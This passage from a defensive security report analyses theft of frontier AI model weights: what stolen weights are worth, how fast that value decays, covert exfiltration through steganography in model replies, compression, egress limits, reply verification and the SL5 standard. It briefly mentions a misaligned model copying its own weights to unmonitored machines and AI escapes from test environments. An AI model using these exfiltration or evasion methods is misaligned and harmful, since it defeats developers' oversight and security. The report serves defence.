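*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to a developer's real network. If a thief needs control of two separately managed systems at once, and holds each independently for 1.3% of the time, the thief holds both for only about 0.02% of the time, or an hour and a half a year, which is less than the copying takes. If either system is enough, the thief has access for about 2.6% of the time. Adding a system therefore helps only when the thief has to get through it, and adding a second place from which someone can read the weights gives the thief more time with access.

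Resets become much more useful when copying is slow. If the file took 60 days to copy, a thief who stayed 15 days on average would need about four successful break-ins to collect it, even if every piece remained usable. At 0.3 break-ins a year, four break-ins would take around 13 years.

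## What a stolen model is worth, and how fast that value falls

A new model is worth far more to a thief than the same model stolen two years later, when anyone can download something better for free. Its value also depends on what the thief wants to do with it and whether they have the machines to run it.

### What thieves want

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable. The developer has more chips and spreads its costs over more customers, so a state such as Russia couldn't match its prices. A model that nobody can buy yet might be an exception, although the developer could respond by releasing its own best model. Selling access publicly would also give the developer a chance to test the stolen model and recognise it as its own.

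Selling the file itself looks only slightly better. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for such a file, but doubts it would get much for its money. The buyer couldn't profit from selling access either, would learn little about how to build the next model, and could get an open-weight model of similar quality for free a few months later. The seller could also keep a copy and sell it again to the buyer's rivals. The Fireworks AI gang was more interested in access tokens than in weights, which fits this argument.

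Other thieves want to use the model themselves. They can retrain it to remove its refusals. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses. An intelligence service could have the model search intercepted messages or look for software flaws without revealing its questions to an American company. The service could also use the weights to calculate which inputs make the model misbehave, and try those inputs on the developer's customers.

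Banerjee thinks a stolen model is worth the most if its developer uses it internally but hasn't released it, and if it speeds up AI research. If such a model made its developer's research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it might speed up its own research enough to take the lead. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that doesn't speed up research may not be worth much more than a released one.

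Activists might publish stolen weights for ideological reasons, but Banerjee considers this unlikely for a state, because other governments would then learn of the theft. A misaligned model might also steal its own weights by copying itself to machines that nobody monitors.

### Chips, software and engineers

Running a stolen model takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 chips. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for the model's working memory. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, running one copy for a year would cost about $630,000.

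A state can easily afford that, and would spend a tiny fraction of what a developer does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Developers spend much of this kind of money on training models and serving customers, and a thief who wants to use a finished model privately doesn't need to do either.

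It is harder to estimate how many copies a thief could run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H100 does, a copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would need five eight-chip servers, so 140,000 such chips could run 3,500 copies. If each copy worked on 50 tasks at once, together they could handle 175,000, which is plenty for a large hacking or intelligence operation but too few to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

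Smuggled chips are only part of China's supply. In Epoch AI's catalogue of AI clusters as of May 2025, about 15% of the computing power was in China and 75% was in the United States. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and both countries have built many more since. China also makes its own chips. A 384-chip Huawei system has about 49 terabytes of memory, enough to hold 17 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

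The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. According to DW, Chinese firms responded to the curbs by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology, and now lag by just a few months. Export controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model China runs and how many research experiments it carries out at once, but they can't stop it from running the model, since it already has far more chips than one copy needs.

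Export controls also make theft more attractive, because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model could steal the weights of one instead. Export controls and weight security therefore work better together, since a state that can neither train a frontier model nor steal one has to wait.

A thief also needs software that feeds requests to the model and divides the work among chips. Free programs do this for common designs, but engineers would have to adapt them to a developer's private architecture and perhaps rewrite parts for Chinese chips. A government that already runs large open-weight models would have engineers who can make these changes, but a criminal gang might not.

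### Why weapons are harder to copy

Stolen designs have often been less useful than the thief hoped. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) compared two attempts to copy a leading power's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that the plans contain only part of the knowledge needed to build them. The rest is largely tacit knowledge, which engineers and organisations gain through practice and can't fully write down.

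Industrial espionage can still benefit the country that does it. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared the information that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989 with productivity in individual industries. They found that espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. But East Germany never caught up, and it never mass-produced the one-megabit memory chip that its engineers showed the country's leaders in 1988.

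The thieves in both studies had to manufacture something, whereas stolen weights can be used as they are. Training a frontier model takes a lot of tacit knowledge, such as how to choose the data or rescue a failing run, but a thief who has the finished file benefits from that knowledge without having to learn it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how well an outside group can run a model from its weights. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, downloaded the weights of this Chinese open-weight model and ran them on its own cloud servers. Its staff used a version with the weights rounded to eight bits, followed the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced the developer's reported scores on two benchmarks. Scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a short prompt that the developer had supplied.

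A thief would have a harder start, because Z.ai had prepared GLM-5.2 for outsiders to use and published instructions. Someone with only a stolen file would have to find good settings by experiment or steal those too. That might take weeks, but it is much easier than learning to build a jet engine. Tacit knowledge becomes a serious obstacle again when the thief wants to train a successor.

### How fast models age

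A stolen model loses much of its advantage once an equally good one is free to download. How long this takes depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and several groups have measured that gap.

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly equalled a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

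*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the answers can end up in the training data, so the private results are probably a better guide to how much a thief would gain.

Some thieves care more about a model's hacking ability than its general ability. Leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the gap then narrowed to four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). By October, the gap was six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

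| Ability | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

In July 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models seemed about to close. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad ranking of text models, and it cost 40% less to use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that had reassured American policymakers might have disappeared. But Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, so the lag differs between abilities.

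Prices give another measure of how fast models age. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

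*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. Both estimates use benchmarks, which are only a rough guide to useful work, and AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers. Price is also a poor measure of value for a state that can't buy a model, or that doesn't want its supplier to see its questions.

The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They think developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Most of what a thief saves by stealing a model would then disappear within a few months.

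### The share of the value that a thief captures

A planner can combine the speed of ageing with the hazard rate of theft, λ. Suppose a model's value falls at a constant rate δ, so that after t years a fraction e^(−δt) remains. The probability density of a theft at time t is λe^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives the expected share of the initial value that a thief captures:

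∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) e^(−δt) dt = λ / (λ + δ).

If the value halves every six months, δ is ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.39 a year. With a theft rate λ of 0.5, the expected share is 0.5 / 1.89, or about 26%. Halving λ to 0.25 lowers the share to 15%. The next table uses the three theft rates from the earlier scenarios as well as 0.5.

| Thefts per year (λ) | Value halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
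|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (slow) | 2% | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.3 (middle) | 10% | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 26% | 42% | 59% |
| 1 (fast) | 26% | 42% | 59% | 74% |

These figures average over very different outcomes. With λ at 0.5 and a six-month half-life, the chance of a theft in the first six months is only 22%, but thefts in that period account for 61% of the expected loss. A developer with limited resources should therefore protect its newest models most strictly, starting before their release.

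A thief who is already inside when training ends is especially damaging because they get the model at its full value. In the middle scenario, the chance of this was 13% or 24%, depending on how quickly the developer finds intruders. Including that chance raises the expected share from 18% to about 28% or 38%.

If a model's value halves every six months, delaying its theft by two months removes about a fifth of its remaining value. Time the thief then spends finding chips or adapting software has the same effect. If that takes three months, the thief loses 29% of what the model was worth on the day of the theft.

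The smooth decline is a simplification. Suppose instead that a stolen model gives the thief a constant benefit until an equally good open-weight model appears L years after its completion, and nothing after that. The expected share of the benefit is then

1 − (1 − e^(−λL)) / (λL).

With λ at 0.5, that is 8% for a lag of four months and 15% for eight months. A thief who only wants what will soon be free therefore gains less than the first formula gives. A six-month half-life gives a higher figure because a quarter of the value is left after a year. That rate may be reasonable for an intelligence service that has adapted the model to its own work.

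### Harm that doesn't fade

A stolen model loses commercial value as better models appear, but if it could help someone make a biological weapon, it still can. If the harm doesn't fade at all, δ is zero and the formula gives a share of 100% for any theft rate above zero. In that case, delay alone only postpones the full harm. AISI similarly describes the risk of misuse from open-weight models as persistent and irreversible.

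Old models can also remain dangerous because their targets change slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which GLM-5.3, then months behind the frontier, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The harm a theft adds depends on which models would be available without it. If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears seven months later, the theft brings the danger forward by at most seven months. If developers keep that ability out of their open models, the stolen copy could add to the danger for as long as it exists.

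Kimi K3's results suggest that the most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread than general ones. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

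That is only partly reassuring, because Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It also got further on average than GLM-5.2, which was released a month earlier.

Constant decay is also a bad assumption for a model that speeds up research. If a thief really could work five times faster, three months with the stolen model would yield 15 months of progress, and the thief might use that progress to build a better model. The benefit would then grow after the original became obsolete. A thief with fewer chips would gain less, because some experiments would have to wait for computing time. If the model made half of the work five times faster and the rest no faster, research would be only 1.7 times faster overall.

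### Distillation and stolen ideas

A state that wants a model's abilities doesn't have to steal its weights if it can train its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

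Distillation lowers the value of stolen weights because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best available substitute. If distillation can provide 70% of a model's value, stealing the weights adds only the other 30%.

But a company can distil only what it can get a model to output. It can't distil an unreleased model that it can't query, and a model that refuses to write hacking tools provides no examples of them to train on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models by such a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. If so, weights remain most worth stealing when the model is unreleased or has abilities that its developer withholds from the public.

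Research ideas are another substitute. RAND's study of these algorithmic insights identifies 44 ways to steal them, in nine categories. Its main recommendation is to compartmentalise, so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. At the highest of its five security levels for insights, developers would need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Researchers would find it much harder to build on each other's ideas, which could slow the progress the secrecy is meant to protect.

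A research secret can stay valuable longer than a set of weights, because a developer can use it in each new model until something better replaces it. But the thief still has to pay to train those models, so chip shortages limit the value of stolen secrets more than the value of stolen weights. Stealing both would be more useful than stealing either alone, since the thief could use the secrets to improve the stolen model. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too.

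The weights reveal the architecture but little about how the developer trained the model. However, Banerjee suggests that if the developer trained it on internal documents, a thief might extract research secrets by asking the model questions. One reader of Banerjee's essay doubted that developers include such documents in training data.

These substitutes also affect how a planner should read the share λ/(λ + δ). If distillation and leaked ideas help rivals catch up faster, so that a model's value halves every three months instead of every six, the expected share falls from 26% to 15% with λ at 0.5. Halving the theft rate would lower the share by the same amount, but faster catch-up by rivals would leave the developer worse off because its own lead would shrink twice as fast.

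## Delaying theft with secure facilities and limits on outgoing data

A one-page answer from a chatbot is about 3 kilobytes. The weights of a large model can take up more than 3 terabytes, over a billion times as much. A thief who copies them over a network has to move far more data than any customer receives, so the owner can make the copying take months instead of hours by limiting how much data leaves.

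### How long copying takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who has already broken into the servers that run a model for customers and can read the unencrypted weights there. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief can't simply send the file. Instead, the thief hides it in the model's ordinary replies to accounts they control. Copying then takes T days:

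T = M × c / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c = 1 means no compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data.

If the defender has the same chance p of discovering the thief every day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

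Brown and colleagues based their numbers loosely on GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They also assumed that each user receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, and that a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. The thief therefore gets 600 megabytes a day and needs 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to copy the uncompressed weights. If the weights are compressed to 1/32 of their size, copying takes about 190 days.

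If the chance of detection, p, is 0.1% a day, compressing the weights raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. That value of p is an assumption, and real espionage cases imply higher detection rates. A thief who compresses the weights succeeds 63% of the time at BRICKSTORM's rate of 0.25% a day, and 34% of the time at the 0.57% rate for espionage in general.

The thief's gain falls further because the model loses value while it is being copied. If that value halves every six months, a copy that takes 190 days is worth about half as much by the time it is complete. With a detection rate of 0.57% a day as well, each extra month of copying cuts the thief's expected gain by about a quarter. This assumes, as Brown and colleagues do, that an incomplete copy is worth very little.

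The results change completely when the service also sends images, sound or video, because the thief can hide much more data in them.

| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time to copy at full size | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 16 years | 190 days |
| The same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
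| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The shortest times assume steady traffic around the clock, but even a theft that took several times longer would leave little chance to respond. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce sound and images, so that only text leaves the machines holding its weights. This doesn't help if a single model produces text, sound and images.

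The number of accounts matters just as much. If identity checks held the thief to 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, copying the compressed weights through text alone would take 51 years. But ten pages a day is far too little for a customer whose AI agents write code all day. If each of the 200,000 accounts received ten times as much text, the time would fall from 190 days to 19.

The model also leaves out two things that would make theft harder. It treats the daily chance of discovery as fixed, although a thief who copies faster should be easier to notice. And it leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which might raise an alarm.

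### How much smaller a stolen copy can be

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further without making the model worse for customers. A thief can compress the model further and repair the damage later with extra training, and so may have to move much less data than the developer's own file contains.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. The compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed weights had preserved nearly all the ability the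 exam measures. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

The evidence for greater compression is weaker. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 1/32 compression ratio in the copying-time model, the score fell to 48.4%. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. It received only a twentieth as much retraining as the small one, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining.

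Brown and colleagues nevertheless project that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They base this projection on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and they didn't test the compressed model's abilities. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage that would ruin long, multi-step work, and the ability to do such work is much of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

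Still, a thief may not need the full file. If a limit on outgoing data makes copying the full file take a year, a copy 16 times smaller would take only 23 days, and one 160 times smaller would take about two days. A developer should base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful, but nobody has measured how small that is for a frontier model.

Changing the weights themselves has so far added little delay. Brown and colleagues trained a model further to make it harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compressing it by only 3–10%. They also examined regularly rewriting the weights in a different but equivalent form, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. They found an easy way around this for a single layer, but restoring a whole model looked much harder. The scheme might therefore delay theft, but it can't be relied on yet. They preferred forensic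 watermarks, which help to identify a stolen copy but don't slow the theft.

### Limits on outgoing data in practice

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. These controls limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. The company aimed to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken through most of its other defences would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

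Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls limits on outgoing data more experimental than its other measures, most of which other companies already used. It adds that to set the limits, staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which had the unplanned benefit of improving their ability to detect and respond to attacks. The escapes of AI models from test environments in 2026 show why this knowledge matters, since limiting one route doesn't stop data from leaving by another that nobody knows about.

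For a company with many customers, a limit on total traffic stops only large transfers. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users would receive 3 terabytes of text a day, almost as much as the uncompressed weights. A limit just above that level would stop somebody from sending several extra terabytes in an afternoon. But the hidden thief in their example uses only 0.02% of the text traffic, which is too little for a company-wide limit to detect.

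Limits for individual servers or data centres are tighter, but a thief may be able to collect different parts of the file from several of them. If ten data centres each had a limit that made copying the whole model take 200 days, a thief inside all ten could finish in 20. The developer therefore has to base its limits on how much data could leak from all sites combined. This is harder when other companies own some of the sites. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent security, and names measures such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. Its examples don't include limits on outgoing data, though the list may not be complete.

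Developers can also send out less legitimate data by compressing replies or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from them. This lets developers lower the limit on outgoing data without turning customers away, and it leaves a thief less text to hide stolen data in.

### Checking that replies are genuine

To catch data hidden in permitted traffic, the developer needs a way to tell whether a reply came from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing a random sample of replies on a separate, trusted server. One of its authors works at Anthropic.

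A language model generates one token, or fragment of text, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses a random number to choose among them. Repeating the calculation with the same model, prompt and random numbers should give almost exactly the same reply. If an intruder changes tokens to carry hidden data, the trusted server can repeat the calculation and find the differences.

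Honest replies also differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently depending on how the work is divided. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. The checker has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, so an intruder can hide data in the choice among acceptable tokens. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some point in a reply, the intruder can hide at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the hidden data, whatever method the intruder uses.

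Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who avoided being flagged could use less than 0.5% of the replies' information capacity. They say this would slow theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a theft that would take about a day takes more than 200 days.

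Two of the published figures are unclear. The example combines a 1-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but at that rate copying the model would take eight days, so the one-day figure is correct only if the unit is gigabytes. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of results gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is more likely because the charts show this rate in percent.

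The difference affects how a developer could use the method. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% per token would produce a false alarm in almost every 500-token reply, while a rate of 0.01% would produce one in about 5% of replies. The developer could hold back and regenerate 5% of replies, but if nearly all replies raised alarms, it could only look for unusual patterns.

The two studies use different baselines, so multiplying Brown and colleagues' 190 days by 200 would not show that the weights are safe for a century. The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who can use the full capacity of the traffic, whereas Brown and colleagues assumed a thief already limited to a tenth of the text sent to 0.2% of users. Multiplying would count part of the same restriction twice.

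Verification takes fairly little compute because the server can check a whole reply in one pass instead of generating it token by token. It can also check only a sample. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 0.2% do, as with the false accounts in Brown and colleagues' scenario, the sample has to be about 2,300. Because of false alarms, a developer would want many more examples before drawing a conclusion. At the 0.2% rate, collecting 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 540,000 replies, which is still a small share of the daily traffic from 100 million users.

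These guarantees depend on several conditions:

- The verification server is honest, and the intruder can't use it to send out the weights.
- The logs record every reply exactly as it left the data centre, and nobody can alter them.
- The intruder can't predict which replies the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the random numbers that the model uses, since the choice itself could carry a message.
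- No data leaves by another route, such as through deliberate variations in the timing of replies.

An intruder who controls the main servers may be able to break some of these conditions too. The developer can make that harder by giving the verification server separate hardware, simpler software and a different team. This server only needs to send out its verdicts, so its limit on outgoing data can be extremely low.

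The results are promising for text, but the experiments used much smaller models than those at the frontier. They also did not include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies by having a small model draft text for a larger one, which could give an intruder more freedom. Checking sampled text does not address data hidden in images or video, where Brown and colleagues found the shortest copying times.

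### The SL5 standard

A developer can restrict outgoing data much more tightly if the same machines don't also have to serve the public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a system. The draft covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It comes from a non-profit task force whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from the leading developers. Its goal is to make SL5 protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

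The standard puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and the limit works even if an intruder secretly controls the software. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

This arrangement suits a model for automating a developer's own research, the main case the task force has in mind. It can't support a chatbot with 100 million users, because the isolated network has no public servers. To sell access to the same model, a developer would have to put a copy of the weights somewhere less secure. SL5 therefore protects a model best before its release, when a thief would gain the most.

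The task force has not yet decided how low the limits on outgoing data should be. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output that has to leave, and that developers otherwise need other controls. Compressing the weights or using the model heavily inside the company could make this condition harder to meet. For example, an enclave whose model writes code for thousands of automated researchers may need to send out a lot of text every day. The draft suggests sending out only high-level plans for experiments and having less capable models outside the enclave carry them out.

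An enclave may run only software that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature. Staff have one of five access levels, and only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort. They must go in pairs, and at least one of them must take part in approving any operation on the weights. The developer rescreens them every 13 months.

At the Los Alamos rate, reducing the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 would lower the annual chance of a new spy among them from about 27% to 1.5%. The smaller group's real risk is probably higher, because recruiters would find it more attractive if everyone in it can reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can screen staff well enough to stop a leading intelligence service, and suggest that governments may have to help.

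The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. They have no wireless devices, and have windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a spy outside might record. Under the agencies' rules, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. The walls and locks have to hold out until the guards arrive.

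### What high security costs

A major drawback of the enclaves is that they slow research. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside them, so researchers examining a model's weights can't try an idea, see the result and immediately change the code. Each new version must be tested and signed before it runs. Researchers can still experiment freely in the less restricted part of the network, but without direct access to the most sensitive models.

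Training could suffer even more. Developers may want to spread a large run over several data centres, which have to exchange updates throughout, but the draft forbids direct connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They suggest, as a speculative idea, synchronising the data centres once a day by carrying disks between them. They haven't settled whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to relax the rule.

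Anthropic recently postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

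The financial cost is harder to estimate. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, just above its planned minimum of 5%. The SL5 measures would add specially constructed buildings, shielded equipment racks, constant escorts and chips with new security features. Developers have to ask for those features while chipmakers are still designing the chips.

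A rough calculation shows how much slowdown is worth accepting for better security. Suppose a developer leads its rival by nine months and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. At the middle estimate of 0.3 thefts a year, the chance of at least one theft within a year is 26%, so the expected loss is about 2.3 months of lead. Security measures that halved the theft rate would save about 1.1 months. If they slowed development by 10%, the developer would lose 1.2 months a year and roughly break even. The measures would therefore be worth a 5% slowdown but not a 20% one.

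This counts only the lead, but governments may also care about weapons or hacking tools that a thief could develop, and would then accept a larger slowdown than a company would. The company also bears the whole slowdown but receives only part of the benefit, which is a reason to expect developers to choose less security than their governments would like.

The task force asks developers to prepare early and switch to full SL5 protection only when they need it, within six months of the decision. This would avoid years of slower research, but developers would have to recognise the danger six months ahead. The chance of a theft during the switch is 14% at a rate of 0.3 thefts a year and 39% at a rate of one a year.

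The models that most need SL5 protection could also exist before the secure facilities do, if AI developers' forecasts are right. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and that Amodei suggested in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself.

### Routes that remain fast

Limits on network traffic don't slow someone who carries the weights out on a disk. Brown et al. and Rinberg et al. both exclude such physical theft from their calculations. The SL5 rules address it with guards, searches for tampering and a requirement to work in pairs. But they also require large transfers between buildings to go by disk, which creates a new opportunity for theft because couriers will sometimes carry complete copies of the weights. When they do, the encryption on those disks matters more than any network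 limit.

Encryption can reduce what a thief has to move off the main servers to a single key. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly protected storage system and then steals the key from the main servers. A typical key is 256 bits long, so even a limit of one kilobyte a day would let it through. The size of the weights protects them only if every copy, including encrypted backups, is behind a similar limit on outgoing data.

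Staff can have legitimate reasons to move large files, and a thief with their passwords can use the same routes. Rinberg and colleagues mention a developer with valid credentials who sends a complete model to outside cloud storage, and a training job that saves its results where other users of the machines can read them. Anthropic's two-party control makes the first kind of theft harder. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This control doesn't help if the second person approves requests without reading them.

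These routes limit how much a developer can gain from slowing network theft alone. In the middle scenario, stopping all hacking would raise the median secrecy time from 2.3 years to 3.6. Stopping every theft through partners as well would raise it to about seven years, if the thieves didn't recruit insiders instead.

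## Detecting a theft during and after the copying

Slowing the copying helps only if the developer notices the theft before it finishes. In the 190-day theft that Brown and colleagues describe, a developer needs about a 1.6% chance of discovering it each day to have a 95% chance of catching the thief in time. That is roughly three times the rate for espionage in general. If the thief finishes in 23 days, the developer needs a 12% chance each day. If the thief can copy the file out in an afternoon, only an alarm that works within hours will help.

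### Watching who reads the weights

A developer can log every attempt to open a weight file and record the account, the model version, the number of bytes and the machine that received them. Some alerts can be triggered by a single odd event, such as a new account reading a whole model at night, while others can track running totals. An insider who takes 5.5 gigabytes a day would never set off an alert set at 50 gigabytes a day, but after 90 days the total would be 495 gigabytes, about a quarter of a two-terabyte file. Compressing the weights doesn't reduce the logged total, because the thief has to read them at full size first.

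The US State Department could write the alert that exposed the 2023 email theft only because it paid for detailed logs, which Microsoft sold as an extra at the time.

False alarms limit how sensitive such alerts can be. If servers and staff legitimately read the weights 1,000 times a day, and the system wrongly flags one read in a thousand, it will raise 365 false alarms a year. At 0.3 thefts a year, analysts would see about 1,200 false alarms for every real theft, and they might well dismiss the real alert too.

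An intruder who controls a server that answers customers' requests can copy the weights from its memory without opening the weight file, so the file's access logs won't record the theft. The developer therefore has to monitor these servers as well as the files.

These inference servers are easier to watch than an office network. As Brown and colleagues point out, they do a single job, taking in requests and sending out replies in a consistent format. A new program or a connection to an unfamiliar address should therefore stand out. In an office, people install software, open strange attachments and send large files to outsiders every day, so almost anything an intruder does resembles normal work. But the servers' workload rises and falls sharply with demand, and a thief who compresses the weights in small batches could hide the extra computing in those swings.

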